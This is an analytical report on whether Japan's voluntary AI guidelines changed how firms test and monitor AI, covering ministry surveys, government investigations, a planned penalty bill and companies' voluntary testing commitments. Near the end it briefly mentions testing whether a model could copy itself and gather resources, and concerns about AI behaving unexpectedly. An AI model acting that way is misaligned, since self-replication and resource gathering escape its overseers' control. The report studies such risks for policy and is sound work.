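The government issued guidelines under Article 13 of the Act on 19 December 2025. They are separate from the AI Guidelines for Business and are meant for everyone from the national government to ordinary citizens, as well as overseas companies that provide AI services in Japan. Under them, firms should set up AI management systems in line with international standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, reduce the risk of misuse and consider how to keep operating if their AI fails. The guidelines do not define "appropriate" development or use.

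Such guidelines can still have indirect legal effects. Clifford Chance expects that following them would help directors if an AI incident led to a dispute over whether they had fulfilled their duties to the company. The hiring firm's board would then have a reason to keep records of its tests even if no regulator asked for them.

Japan's AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 within the government's Information-technology Promotion Agency. It has published a guide to evaluating AI safety, released a testing tool and compared Japan's AI Guidelines for Business with the US government's framework for managing AI risks. This work makes testing cheaper for firms that want to do it. Firms do not need a license from the institute to release AI systems.

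### Why guidance may carry more weight in Japan

Japanese ministries have long steered industries through administrative guidance, meaning requests, recommendations and advice that firms have no legal duty to follow. Supporters of soft law argue that such guidance constrains firms more than the legal texts suggest. A bank or telecommunications carrier deals with the same regulator for decades and may need its goodwill when applying for a licence or seeking a favourable reading of an unclear rule, so it may treat a request as an instruction. A publicized dispute with a ministry could also hurt the firm's reputation with customers and business partners.

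The AI Guidelines for Business build on such ties. Companies took part in the studies behind them, and the appendix describes how ten companies, including NEC, Fujitsu and SoftBank, govern their AI. A scandal over an untested system would be particularly embarrassing for a company that the ministries had presented as an example. The government also buys AI, and in May 2025 it adopted guidelines for purchasing generative AI that draw on the AI Guidelines for Business. A ministry could therefore ask for evidence of testing when it buys a system, even where it has no regulatory power to demand it.

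This pressure may not reach most AI firms. Japan's Administrative Procedure Act forbids officials from treating a firm unfavourably because it declined to follow administrative guidance. Officials may find quiet ways around that ban, but only if the firm needs something from them. The hiring firm needs no licence to sell its tool, and a foreign developer with few staff in Japan may care little about a ministry's goodwill. If this is right, guidance should affect large companies in regulated industries the most and start-ups and foreign firms the least.

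Informal pressure also leaves few public records. If a bank starts testing its chatbot more thoroughly after a meeting with officials, outsiders may never hear of the meeting and may credit the published guidelines instead.

### A comply-or-explain code for generative AI

In 2026 the government added a code on generative AI and intellectual property that asks firms to follow each principle or explain why they don't. This comply-or-explain format makes the code stronger soft law than the AI Guidelines for Business, because outsiders can notice when a firm does neither and can compare the explanations of those that respond. The code still carries no penalty, and some firms may comply only formally, as with the Corporate Governance Code.

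The code calls on firms that develop or provide generative AI to publish an outline of their models, the data they used for training and the steps they take to protect intellectual property. Under the draft that the government released for comment in December 2025, rights holders who were taking or preparing legal action could also ask a firm whether its training data included material from particular web addresses.

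These disclosures concern training data and copyright, not safety testing. A chatbot developer could publish everything the code calls for and still release an untested product. The code probably wouldn't cover the hiring firm if its model only sorts applications and generates no text or images.

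## Have Japanese firms changed what they do?

Many Japanese firms now have written rules for AI, and some used the AI Guidelines for Business to write them. There is much less evidence that the guidelines have changed how firms test or monitor their systems. Almost all the evidence comes from surveys in which firms describe their own conduct.

### Two surveys of trade association members

The communications ministry (MIC, 総務省) has surveyed firms about the guidelines twice. The first survey, from October 2024, was an online questionnaire sent to members of three trade associations (総務省, *「AI事業者ガイドラインの普及・浸透及びAIガバナンスの取組状況等に関する実態把握調査」集計結果*, 2024). It received 80 responses from 70 firms, because several firms answered more than once, and 61% of the responses came from IT and communications companies. The second survey, in October and November 2025, received 120 responses from 112 firms (総務省, *AI事業者ガイドラインに関する事業者アンケートの結果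 概要*, 2026).

| Share of responses | 2024 | 2025 | Level of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know of the guidelines | 79% | 81% | Knowledge |
| Share or use them across the company | 19% | 35% | Knowledge or policy |
| Have used them in their AI governance work | 40% | 46% | Mostly policy |
| Have used the checklist or worksheet | 9% | Not asked | Policy, perhaps some practice |

Six months after Version 1.0 of the guidelines came out, most respondents to the ministry's first survey already knew about it, usually from news articles or the ministries' own announcements. This fits the prediction that guidance alone can inform firms.

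The figure for company-wide use is harder to interpret because the ministry combined sharing the document and using it in one answer. A firm could choose that answer whether it had emailed the document to all its staff or rebuilt its release process.

The checklist comes closest to practice, since staff have to compare what the firm does with what it should do. Only seven respondents had used the checklist or the worksheet, while 36 knew of them but had not used them. Even those seven may not have tested anything, because none of the checklist's main questions directly covers testing before release.

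Neither survey provides evidence that the guidelines affected firms' decisions about their AI systems. The ministry did not ask whether a firm had delayed, changed or withdrawn a system because of the guidelines.

### What firms use the guidelines for

Thirty-two respondents had used the guidelines in 2024. Of these, 24 had written or updated internal rules and 14 had shared the document as something their organisation should follow. Six had passed it on to group companies or business partners, and one had cited it in an agreement with an outside party. The most common uses in 2025 were again writing rules and sharing the document, along with listing the risks that matter most to the firm.

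Some firms described more concrete practices in 2025. One had added items from the guidelines to the risk assessment in its information security system, which could affect what it releases if a poor assessment can delay a project. Another firm's staff read through the guidelines together at the start of every development project. Others hold quarterly study sessions, consult the guidelines when reviewing contracts, or use them to decide how to manage data quality in a customer's project.

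One firm reviews its internal checklist and governance structure each time the ministries revise the guidelines, which is how agile governance is supposed to work.

The clearest link between soft law and practice is in one company's answer to the 2024 survey. The company based its published AI principles on the MIC guidelines that preceded the current ones, then wrote internal rules to match. It now assesses risks at the planning stage whenever it develops, provides or uses an AI system. It did not say whether an assessment had ever stopped a project.

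Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications also asked firms what they had gained from the guidelines. Some said they had noticed gaps in their own governance, which suggests they learned something new. Others said they had been able to write their rules more efficiently. These firms might have written similar rules anyway, in which case the guidelines saved them time but did not change their policies. The ministry did not ask what firms would have done without the guidelines, so its surveys can't show how many were in this position.

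### Could the increase be due to chance?

The share of respondents who had used the guidelines rose by six points between the surveys. Samples this small can differ by that much even if nothing has changed. For two random samples, the 95% margin of error on the difference is:

margin = 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares in the two surveys, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of responses. For use of the guidelines:

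1.96 × √[(0.40 × 0.60)/80 + (0.46 × 0.54)/120] ≈ 0.14

The margin is therefore 14 points either way. The true change could be anything from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 20, so the survey is weak evidence that use increased. The two-point rise in awareness is also well within its margin of about 11 points.

Company-wide sharing or use rose by 16 points, from 19% to 35%. The margin of error for these percentages is about 12 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the rise. A real increase is also plausible because 30 of the 80 respondents in 2024 said they were considering it. If half of them had gone ahead, the share would have reached about 38%.

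However, the formula assumes a random sample, and neither survey used one. The ministry also added members of two more associations to the 2025 survey, including the AI Governance Association, an industry group for companies that want to manage AI risks. Its members are probably more likely than other firms to use the guidelines.

The whole increase could be due to selection. Suppose that 80 of the 120 responses in 2025 came from the original three associations, and that these firms answered exactly as in 2024. Fifteen of them would report company-wide sharing or use. To reach 35% overall, or 42 responses, 27 of the 40 respondents from the new associations would have to report it too. That is 68%, which is high but believable for firms that joined a group devoted to AI governance. The ministry could check for selection by publishing the 2025 results for the original associations alone.

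Firms' stated plans are also weak evidence of what they go on to do. In 2024, 26 respondents had not used any of the government's AI guidelines but planned to. If they had all gone on to use the current version, the share of users would have risen from 40% to 73%. The second survey found 46%, although it did not follow the same firms.

### Why some firms hold back

The 2024 survey let respondents describe their difficulties in their own words. These answers show what some firms struggle with, but not how common each problem is.

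One difficulty is cost. A respondent said that following the guidelines made pilot projects, which test whether an idea works, more expensive without benefiting the customer or the supplier. The respondent made an exception for large corporate customers that follow the guidelines themselves. This is only one answer, but the exception is what we would expect if pressure from business customers matters.

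Another supplier worried that it might lose business by following the guidelines, because it assumed that many firms did not take them seriously without legal force. It also found it hard to get developers and users to do their part. A binding rule could reduce the fear of losing business, since competitors would have to comply too, but it would not by itself make a pilot project cheaper.

Firms also found the guidance vague. The checklist has yes-or-no questions about what a firm has done, and one respondent pointed out that some people would not know how much they had to do to answer yes. Another did not know how to judge whether the results of an AI search were credible. That firm needed a test method, which a list of principles does not provide.

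Some of the problems were internal. A small company said it had little trouble telling all its staff about the guidelines but had not managed to build checks into its development process. On contract work, its clients controlled the data and ran the finished system, so it had limited influence over either. Another firm found it laborious to reconcile its existing rules with the guidelines, and expected to do so again whenever the ministries updated them.

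### Do firms review AI before launch and check it afterwards?

The most direct evidence comes from a different survey, which MIC commissioned for its annual white paper on communications. 総務省's *企業等におけるAI利用の進展* (2026), a chapter of that white paper, compares how firms in four countries say they manage the risks of generative AI. One possible answer, having experts review a product or service when the firm plans or introduces it, is close to pre-deployment testing. Another, evaluating the product or service regularly afterwards, is close to post-deployment monitoring.

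| Measure in place (% of firms) | Japan | US | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company-wide guidelines | 41.1 | 50.4 | 39.6 | 40.3 |
| Department or person responsible for AI governance | 35.9 | 44.9 | 49.6 | 58.4 |
| Expert review at planning or introduction | 26.1 | 52.5 | 38.1 | 59.0 |
| Regular evaluation after introduction | 29.1 | 45.7 | 42.2 | 51.9 |
| Tools that detect risks or block attacks | 10.4 | 19.9 | 20.7 | 31.4 |
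| No measures, or none known to the respondent | 16.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

Japanese firms were about as likely as German and Chinese ones to have company-wide guidelines, but much less likely to have expert reviews. In Japan, guidelines were 15 percentage points more common than reviews. Reviews were slightly more common than guidelines in the US and far more common in China. Japanese firms therefore seem to be further behind in their practices than in their written policies.

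Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications suggests that this is because firms in the other countries more often put generative AI into products for customers, while Japanese firms use it mainly for internal work such as taking minutes and drafting emails. A firm has less reason to convene experts over a tool that summarises meetings than over a chatbot that can promise customers refunds. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how firms use AI rather than how careful they are. Respondents in some countries may also be more willing than others to say they have a measure in place.

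These answers are closer to testing and monitoring than anything in the two surveys about the guidelines, but they don't fully measure either. An expert review might involve running hundreds of test questions or just reading the supplier's brochure, and regular evaluation might mean reading chatbot transcripts or asking staff whether they like the tool. The white paper's question did not cover which failures firms looked for, how often they found any, or what they did next. It also did not separate firms that follow the AI Guidelines for Business from those that do not, so the figures don't measure the guidelines' effect.

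Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), now called the Innovation Platform Agency in English, surveyed a broader sample. It picked 10,000 firms at random from a company database, with quotas for industry and size, and received 1,799 valid responses between April and June 2026, according to IPA's *DX動向2026（データ集）* (2026). IPA did not rely on trade associations to find firms, though careful firms may still have been more likely to reply.

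IPA's *DX動向2026* (2026) reports that, among firms using, trialling or considering AI, 32.5% had company-wide guidelines or rules and 28.8% had an AI policy that they had communicated to staff. Only 3.7% had published a policy, and 16.7% had neither a policy nor rules. Risk management specific to AI was in place at 14.2%. This again suggests that more firms have adopted policies than have put them into practice, although the 14.2% may leave out firms that handle AI within their ordinary risk assessments, like the one that added AI items to its security system.

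IPA also asked firms about issues they expected to face in using AI, and only 12.9% said they had responded, or were responding, to laws and guidelines in Japan and abroad. More than half had not considered the matter. The question differs from MIC's, but the gap between 12.9% and the 81% awareness in MIC's survey is large enough to suggest that members of the surveyed associations are not typical of Japanese firms.

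### Large and small firms

Large firms are much more likely to use AI. IPA's *国内企業のDX動向・AI活用動向のポイントを公開* (2026) reports that nearly 80% of firms with more than 1,000 employees had adopted it, compared with 16.6% of those with about 100 or fewer. The research firm Teikoku Databank found a smaller gap for generative AI in March 2026. In its survey of 10,312 businesses, 63.6% of firms with over 1,000 employees used it, compared with 29.6% of those with five or fewer, according to Kyodo News (2026).

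Estimates of generative AI use across all firms vary even more. Teikoku Databank put it at 34.5% and IPA at 44.0%, while the white paper found that 86.4% of firms used it in at least one part of their business. The white paper left out respondents who did not know their company's policy on generative AI, and most of its Japanese respondents appear to be from large firms. Its figures on reviews and evaluation are therefore probably too high for Japanese business as a whole.

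The white paper also compares large and small Japanese firms on the same risk measures:

| Measure in place (% of firms) | Large firms | Small and medium-sized firms | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-wide guidelines | 44.9 | 29.1 | 15.8 |
| Department or person responsible for AI governance | 36.0 | 35.4 | 0.6 |
| Expert review at planning or introduction | 27.1 | 22.8 | 4.3 |
| Regular evaluation after introduction | 29.6 | 27.8 | 1.8 |
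| No measures, or none known to the respondent | 13.8 | 24.1 | −10.3 |

Large and small firms differ a lot in whether they have written guidelines, but only a little in whether they review and evaluate their AI. This may be because large firms need written rules to coordinate thousands of employees, while a small firm's manager can just check the system. But the small company that struggled to build checks into its development process is a counterexample.

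The narrow gaps between large and small firms may also be misleading. The white paper's percentages are consistent with answers from 247 large firms and 79 smaller ones. With samples of that size, the four-point gap in expert reviews has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the true gap could be much wider or could favour small firms. The gap in written guidelines is larger than its margin of error of about 12 points.

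The percentages also suggest that these answers came only from firms that reported some organised use of generative AI. About 73% of large firms did so, compared with 49% of smaller ones. If firms without organised use have no expert reviews, the share with reviews falls to roughly

- 0.73 × 27.1% ≈ 20% of large firms
- 0.49 × 22.8% ≈ 11% of smaller firms

On this estimate, large firms are almost twice as likely as small firms to have expert reviews, mainly because more of them use AI in an organised way. Many small firms may have no AI system that needs an expert review, so the comparison doesn't show that small firms are careless.

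Large firms have more lawyers and security staff, and they would probably write more rules even without government guidance. The difference between large and small firms is therefore also not evidence that the guidelines work better on large ones. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know what each firm did before April 2024.

Business records could help, since they do not depend on what firms say about themselves. 小西 and 久保 (2026), in *生成AI導入初期における中小企業の利用行動*, used data from a cloud accounting service to track when small and medium-sized firms started paying for generative AI between 2022 and 2025. Firms in different industries started at about the same time, but later use depended mostly on their industry and the digital tools they already had. The study did not cover testing. Researchers could use similar data to look for payments to testing firms, though this would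 miss firms that test their own AI.

### Monitoring at firms that have joined an AI governance group

Members of the AI Governance Association should be among the Japanese firms most likely to monitor their AI well. The association had 126 full members in November 2025, including banks, insurers, manufacturers and technology companies. It offers them a self-assessment of 36 governance measures, which it links to the AI Guidelines for Business and other standards. *AIガバナンスをめぐる経営・実務の現状と課題* (佐久間, 2025), by the association's executive director, presents the results from 37 members that completed the self-assessment in September 2025.

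Most of these firms had named someone responsible for AI and made rules for its use, often by extending controls they already had. They had made less progress on continuous risk management, technical defences against misuse and attacks, and third-party verification. Many were still deciding whether they needed a separate procedure for AI incidents.

One member said it assessed risks only when planning a system and before putting it into operation. It was still considering how to carry out regular checks afterwards. Another member already kept logs that its staff and customers could inspect after launch, and met regularly with customers to discuss how the system was running.

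These results are self-assessments from fewer than a third of the association's members, and firms with little to report had less reason to take part. Both would tend to make the results look too good, so the weakness in monitoring is probably real. It matters most at nine of the 37 firms, where at least one AI system's output reached people outside the company without anyone checking it first.

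## What happened when Japan's government asked companies to cooperate?

Japan's government has asked particular companies for information or changes without any power to compel them. Surveys depend on firms that choose to reply, but with these requests officials know who did not cooperate. Many companies answered, but some did not. In November 2026 the government outlined a bill that would let it punish providers of the most advanced AI for refusing.

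### Online platforms left some questions unanswered

The most detailed record is about disinformation rather than AI. In 2024 the communications ministry asked companies that run online platforms how they deal with false information in Japan. The ministry's draft summary, *プラットフォーム事業者ヒアリングの結果（案）*, covers services such as Yahoo! News, LINE, YouTube, TikTok and LinkedIn. It separates domestic companies from those with headquarters abroad, and uses set phrases for the number of companies that gave an answer ("almost all", for example, means all but one).

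| Companies that gave a clear answer on | Domestic | Foreign |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users in Japan | Half | Fewer than half |
| Which false information their policies cover | Fewer than half | All but one |
| Posts removed or hidden in Japan under those policies | Half | All but one |
| Staff who can handle reports in Japanese | All | None |
| Target time for dealing with those reports | All but one | None |
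| Number of reports received, and how many led to action | Fewer than half | None |

Foreign companies did better than domestic ones at explaining their policies and counting the posts they had removed. But none gave a clear figure for the staff who handle reports in Japanese. Some said the number kept changing, or that they kept it secret for security and business reasons. The ministry needed such figures to judge whether a company had enough staff to carry out its global policy in Japan.

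A company that withholds its staff numbers may still have plenty of moderators. Some companies said they did not collect certain figures, and some foreign companies apply a single policy worldwide, so those foreign companies may have had nothing specific to Japan to report. The hearings are therefore better evidence of what companies will tell a ministry than of how well they moderate.

### The first investigations under the AI Promotion Act

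Officials chose two subjects for their first investigations under Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act. One was AI that makes sexual deepfakes, which are fake sexual images or videos of real people. The other was AI in hiring and staff evaluation.

Japan's Cabinet Office checked about 50 web apps that could reportedly make sexual deepfakes and found that only a few still could. The cloud companies hosting the apps had suspended them, or warned their operators to disable the function, for breaking the terms of service. The Cabinet Office does not credit this change to any guideline or government request. Because an app must follow its cloud host's terms or find another host, the case supports the idea that business partners can make firms comply where guidance cannot.

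Hosting companies have less control over software that people run on their own computers, which keeps working once it has been downloaded. Officials found at least 10,000 downloadable apps for generating images or video, including some that can make sexual deepfakes. These apps take more skill to set up, but instructions circulate online, and the Cabinet Office concluded that even secondary school students could use them. People mostly share the results in closed online groups, so officials thought they had probably not seen the full extent of the problem.

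For the investigation into hiring, officials interviewed several of the main developers of AI for personnel work, who described various measures to make their systems fair and transparent. Several employers that used such systems told officials that people made the final decisions. The Cabinet Office had found no major problem so far, but warned that some of the many new AI interview systems might be developed with too little attention to fairness.

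That warning matters because leading developers are the most likely to have good answers. A small firm that had never checked its interview software for bias would be more informative, but it might be less willing to talk. Officials may also have found little harm partly because few employers in Japan used these systems. The Cabinet Office cites OECD figures from 2024 that put the use of AI in staff evaluation at 11% in Japan, compared with 36% in the EU and 90% in the US.

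One employer did disclose more, after a dispute under labour law. A union had asked the employer for information about its plans to use AI in staff evaluations, then complained to Tokyo's labour commission, which can order remedies for unfair labour practices. The two sides settled in 2024 after the employer promised to disclose information properly and explained that people would make the final evaluations. Officials investigating under Article 16 had no such legal procedure to use.

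### Grok

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is available on his social network X. In January 2026, governments in several countries were trying to stop users from generating sexualised images of women and minors with it. Japan's Cabinet Office asked X to make immediate improvements, according to Kaneko's Reuters report *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images*, which does not date the request.

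On 14 January, xAI announced that it had stopped Grok users from editing images of real people in revealing clothing and had blocked users in some places from generating such images. On 16 January, Kimi Onoda, the minister responsible for AI strategy, said that X had not responded to Japan's request. She said the government would consider "all possible options, including legal measures" if the situation did not improve.

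The announced changes therefore came before the minister's complaint. Onoda may have meant only that X had not replied to the Cabinet Office, or she may have thought the changes inadequate. A company can change its product without answering a government's letter, so the lack of a reply does not prove that the request had no effect.

It would be just as hard to credit Japan with the changes. Britain and Canada were investigating too, and Malaysia and Indonesia had temporarily blocked Grok. Unlike a request alone, a block deprives a company of users, and xAI would probably have acted even if Japan had not asked. A change that only Japan had asked for, or that applied only in Japan, would be better evidence that the request worked.

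The way xAI restricted image generation also suggests that laws mattered. It blocked users by location only "where it's illegal", without naming the places. If xAI applied that test literally, it would have blocked Japanese users only from what it thought Japanese law prohibited, and a government request alone would not have been enough.

### The working group's verdict on Article 16

In October 2026 the Cabinet Office convened a working group to review Japan's AI legislation. Its seven members included academics, lawyers, the head of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of the business federation Keidanren. *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026), a 日本時事新聞 news report that draws on the Cabinet Office's papers, describes the minutes of the first meeting. One comment, which the minutes do not attribute to an individual member, was that voluntary information-gathering under Article 16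 worked in some places but not others, and that it might be time to require certain disclosures by law.

Members also saw gaps in what Article 16 covers. It refers to cases where someone's rights have already been violated, so they asked whether the government could demand reports when harm was only likely. Industry-specific laws regulate many uses of AI, but one member pointed out that no such rules apply while a company is developing or experimenting with a model.

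The group's draft outline of 18 November went further, stating that the government had carried out investigations under Article 16 and that some firms had not cooperated. The outline did not name the firms or the investigations, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026). Nothing in the outline confirms that X was one of these firms. How serious the refusals were depends on how many there were and which firms refused. Two refusals among 100 requests would be a minor problem, unless they came from the two companies whose models posed the greatest risk.

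The group had other reasons to propose a binding law. It cited growing concern since the start of 2026 about AI behaving unexpectedly and about its use in cyberattacks and in terrorism with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It also cited the duties that the EU and California already impose on AI companies. The government might well have proposed new powers even if every firm had cooperated.

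### Who the proposed law would cover

The officials supporting the working group proposed new legal duties only for specific severe risks from AI systems above a certain level of capability. Existing laws and guidelines would continue to deal with other risks from those systems, and with all risks from less capable ones.

The group had not decided how capable an AI system must be for the law to apply. The EU and California base their thresholds on the amount of computation used to train a model. Someone at the first meeting objected that capable models will need less computation in future, so whether the law applies should also depend on what they can do in tests.

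A foreign service would be covered if enough people in Japan used it. The group also considered leaving out services whose specialised purpose makes them low-risk. Firms that build someone else's model into their own product would probably not have the same duties as the model's provider, because the group thought it more sensible for the provider to take the safety measures. Kyodo News reported in November that the penalties would not apply to AI users, according to the Chinese site IT Home.

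The retailer with a customer service chatbot would therefore probably have no new duties, even if the chatbot ran on a model that the law covered. The firm that sells a hiring tool would probably also be exempt, since its product is specialised and unfair hiring is not among the severe risks. The AI Guidelines for Business would still apply to both firms, as would any other relevant laws.

### From a safety duty to a penalty

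Suppose that a company offers a highly capable chatbot in Japan, and someone uses it to break into a hospital's computers. Under the proposal, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The company must already have taken safety measures. Kyodo's examples are making the AI refuse questions about how to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and preventing it from unexpectedly breaking into other companies' servers.
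2. The company reports the incident to the government if the harm is serious.
3. The government can require more information, which might include the results of the company's safety tests.
4. If the government considers the company's measures inadequate, it recommends improvements.
5. If the company ignores the recommendation, the government orders it to act.
6. If the company disobeys the order, it faces a penalty. It can also face one for failing to report.

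The working group described these penalties as indirect. It wanted to punish companies for refusing to respond when the government asks for a report or tells them to improve their safety measures, not for how they develop or use AI. This approach resembles the METI study group's earlier idea that prosecutors should hold off if a firm cooperates after an accident.

The outline is less clear about whether a company would be penalized for not reporting an incident. Its list of legal provisions includes penalties for breaching the duty to report, which could apply to such a company. But elsewhere it describes penalties only for firms that do not respond to officials, and officials may not know to ask about an unreported incident.

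This design gives the government a much better chance of getting answers from companies, but less control over what they do before release. A company that skips its safety tests can avoid the fine, however large, by reporting as required and obeying every order to fix the problem. The main reasons to test early would be the duty itself, the cost of an incident and the embarrassment of having to report one. The officials' draft of 11 November also left open whether the rules would apply to research and development or only to the service on offer, so it is unclear whether the law would require any testing before release.

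### How large are the penalties, and how far has the bill got?

Faisal (2026) reports in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, an article on the technology site Paktechstan, that businesses that disobey orders could be fined up to 100 million yen (about $628,000). The article also lists prison terms of up to a year for individuals, on-site inspections, and the public naming of companies that ignore recommendations or orders. Kyodo's report gives no amounts, and neither does the Japanese news agency Jiji Press. The working group's outline of 18 November did not specify the type of penalty or its maximum. The figures may be right, but they are unconfirmed. A fine of that size would matter much more to a start-up than to Google.

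A government panel outlined a draft of the amendment bill on 27 November 2026, and the government wants to finish it early and submit it to parliament, Jiji reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). Faisal expects the government to submit it in the ordinary session of 2027, which usually opens in January. Until the amendment takes effect, firms can refuse a request under Article 16 without penalty.

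### What the companies told the working group

The working group heard from six companies on 11 November. Three were Japanese (NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions) and three were American (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI). The American companies sent their views partly through their Japanese branches. The Cabinet Office published four of the submissions but kept Sakana AI's and OpenAI's private.

Anthropic said that voluntary efforts by AI developers were not enough. It supported clear rules and government oversight, but only for developers of the most advanced models. It would accept binding duties to report serious incidents and to produce a risk report every six months. It also wanted countries to accept the same model evaluation and report, and proposed that reports under the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's voluntary scheme, should count towards a legal duty.

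Google advised the government against a rigid approach and against duties that apply before a company releases its AI. If the government did require incident reports, Google wanted them limited to cases such as those that had caused serious harm in Japan, and aligned with existing rules on reporting cyber incidents. It also argued that safety standards should apply to every provider, whatever its size or country and whether or not it publishes its model's weights, the numbers needed to run the model.

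SB Intuitions, a SoftBank subsidiary that develops language models, asked the government to request only the information it needed and to protect trade secrets. It was also concerned that if the rules did not cover services provided from abroad, Japanese companies would have to pay for safety measures while their foreign competitors did not. A respondent to the communications ministry's 2024 survey had a similar worry about following voluntary guidelines that others ignored.

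Each company has a commercial interest in its position. Anthropic could comply with a Japanese rule more cheaply if Japan accepted a report it already writes for another scheme. Google's proposal would let it launch without first satisfying Japanese officials. Their arguments could still be right, but Anthropic's support for binding rules is more informative than Google's position because Anthropic would be accepting duties it could have opposed.

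The outline has much in common with the submissions. It would cover foreign services, respect trade secrets, avoid duplicate paperwork and keep Japan's rules in line with other countries' rules. The overlap could reflect the companies' influence, although members had raised the problem of enforcing rules against foreign firms before the companies spoke.

### Did voluntary cooperation fail?

Voluntary cooperation may have failed with the firms that mattered most. Foreign platforms withheld figures that domestic ones provided, a minister was not satisfied with X's response, and some firms refused to help with investigations. An earlier Kyodo News report, also relayed by IT Home, described the planned penalties as a way to deal with malicious companies that refuse to talk. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026), a longer version of the Jiji report, suggests that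 the government had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind when it drafted the duty to prevent cyberattacks.

That doesn't mean either company had refused to cooperate. Both took part in the working group's hearing, and the government may have them in mind simply because their models are so capable. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that requests alone do not reliably get information from companies that have little to lose by refusing. This fits the expectation that administrative guidance has the least effect on foreign firms.

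The other reading is that the government still prefers soft law almost everywhere. The working group wrote that regulating AI development and use in general would be inappropriate, and it favored keeping guidelines and existing laws for most risks. A separate group of experts has been reviewing the risks listed in the AI Guidelines for Business since August 2026, as 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026) reports. This review suggests that the government does not plan to abandon the guidelines.

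Both readings can be true, because the government can want binding powers over a few companies and guidelines for thousands of others. But the government's decision to keep the guidelines is not evidence that they work, since it may be keeping them because they cost little and are unlikely to discourage investment.

The amendment could provide some of the missing evidence. If the threat of a law changes behaviour, companies that expect to be covered should strengthen their testing and incident handling before parliament votes, while similar companies just below the capability threshold should change less. Researchers would still have to separate the effect of Japan's bill from that of the EU and Californian laws, which already apply to some of the same companies.

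## Have the leading AI developers kept their voluntary promises on testing?

The leading AI developers have kept some of their promises. The largest ones test their models before release, and most have published a policy on what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. They have been slower to let outsiders check the tests, and four of them have weakened earlier promises to stop work on a model they could not make safe. Some were testing before they promised anything, so only part of this testing can be due to the promises.

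### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitment closest to pre-deployment testing was to red-team new models, which means having people attack a model to find out how it could cause harm. The companies promised to use both their own staff and outside experts, and to examine risks including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and bias. They also promised to publish their safety evaluations, protect their model weights from theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws.

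The White House set no penalty for breaking the commitments, did not define how much testing was enough, and created no way of checking what companies did. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assesses all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the eight commitments. Two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator, looking for evidence in the company's own publications up to the end of 2024. They agreed 76% of the time and settled the other cases in discussion with their co-authors.

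The average score was 52%, or 53% to 54% in other versions of the paper. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17% in the paper's summary but 23% in its detailed scores, where Palantir has full marks instead of none. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies had published nothing that earned them a point for security.

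The average for red-teaming was 35%. These are the indicators most relevant to testing, with one on general reporting for comparison:

| Indicator | Companies that met it (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Reports what its model can do | 16 |
| Red-teams with outside experts | 8 |
| Red-teams internally | 7 |
| Publishes safety evaluations | 5 |
| Red-teams for every risk in the commitment | 2 |
| Gives its safety teams resources or authority | 2 |

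Every company described its model's abilities, which helps sell the model, but fewer than a third published safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for all the listed risks.

The last indicator comes closest to evidence that safety work affects launches, since a safety team with authority can delay one. Google and Inflection met it because they had built safety assessments into their launch process. OpenAI, which had the highest overall score, did not meet it. Inflection scored zero on red-teaming, so although it had described a process for acting on risks, it had not shown that it red-teamed its models.

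### Why a low score may not mean a broken promise

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, so the company may still have acted on the commitment. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company could red-team every model, publish nothing, and still have kept its promise to red-team. Companies also have a good reason not to publish how they protect model weights, because the details could help a thief.

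High scores can mislead too. The average for marking AI-generated images and sound was 92%, mostly because companies that generate neither received the points automatically. Companies could also earn a point for a single constructive step. Meta received a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes child abuse harder to detect.

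It isn't always clear what a company had promised. The July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and the others then available. A company whose models never exceeded that level could argue that it had promised nothing about them. Some of the later signatories hardly develop models, so a low score for protecting model weights is weak evidence that they are careless.

A year after the first commitments, MIT Technology Review asked the original seven companies about them, and six answered. It found some progress on red-teaming and on marking AI-generated content, but less on public reporting and sharing information. These findings broadly agree with the scores, though they also rely on the companies' own accounts.

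None of this evidence measures the effect of the commitments. A company that had red-teamed its models for years would get the same point as one that started because of its promise. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. The two-month head start is unlikely to explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to act before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues think the first group's existing business practices were probably closer to the commitments, which would make the gap a result of selection rather than of signing. Scoring the same companies on what they had published by June 2023 would help to separate the two, but the study did not do this.

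### What the companies had tested before July 2023

The public record from before the commitments partly fills this gap, and it suggests that at least the top scorers would have tested anyway. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. In GPT-4's system card, OpenAI reported that more than 50 outside experts had helped test the model for risks such as cyberattacks and advice on dangerous chemicals. An outside group had also tested whether it could copy itself and gather resources. OpenAI was already doing much of what it promised the White House four months after the release.

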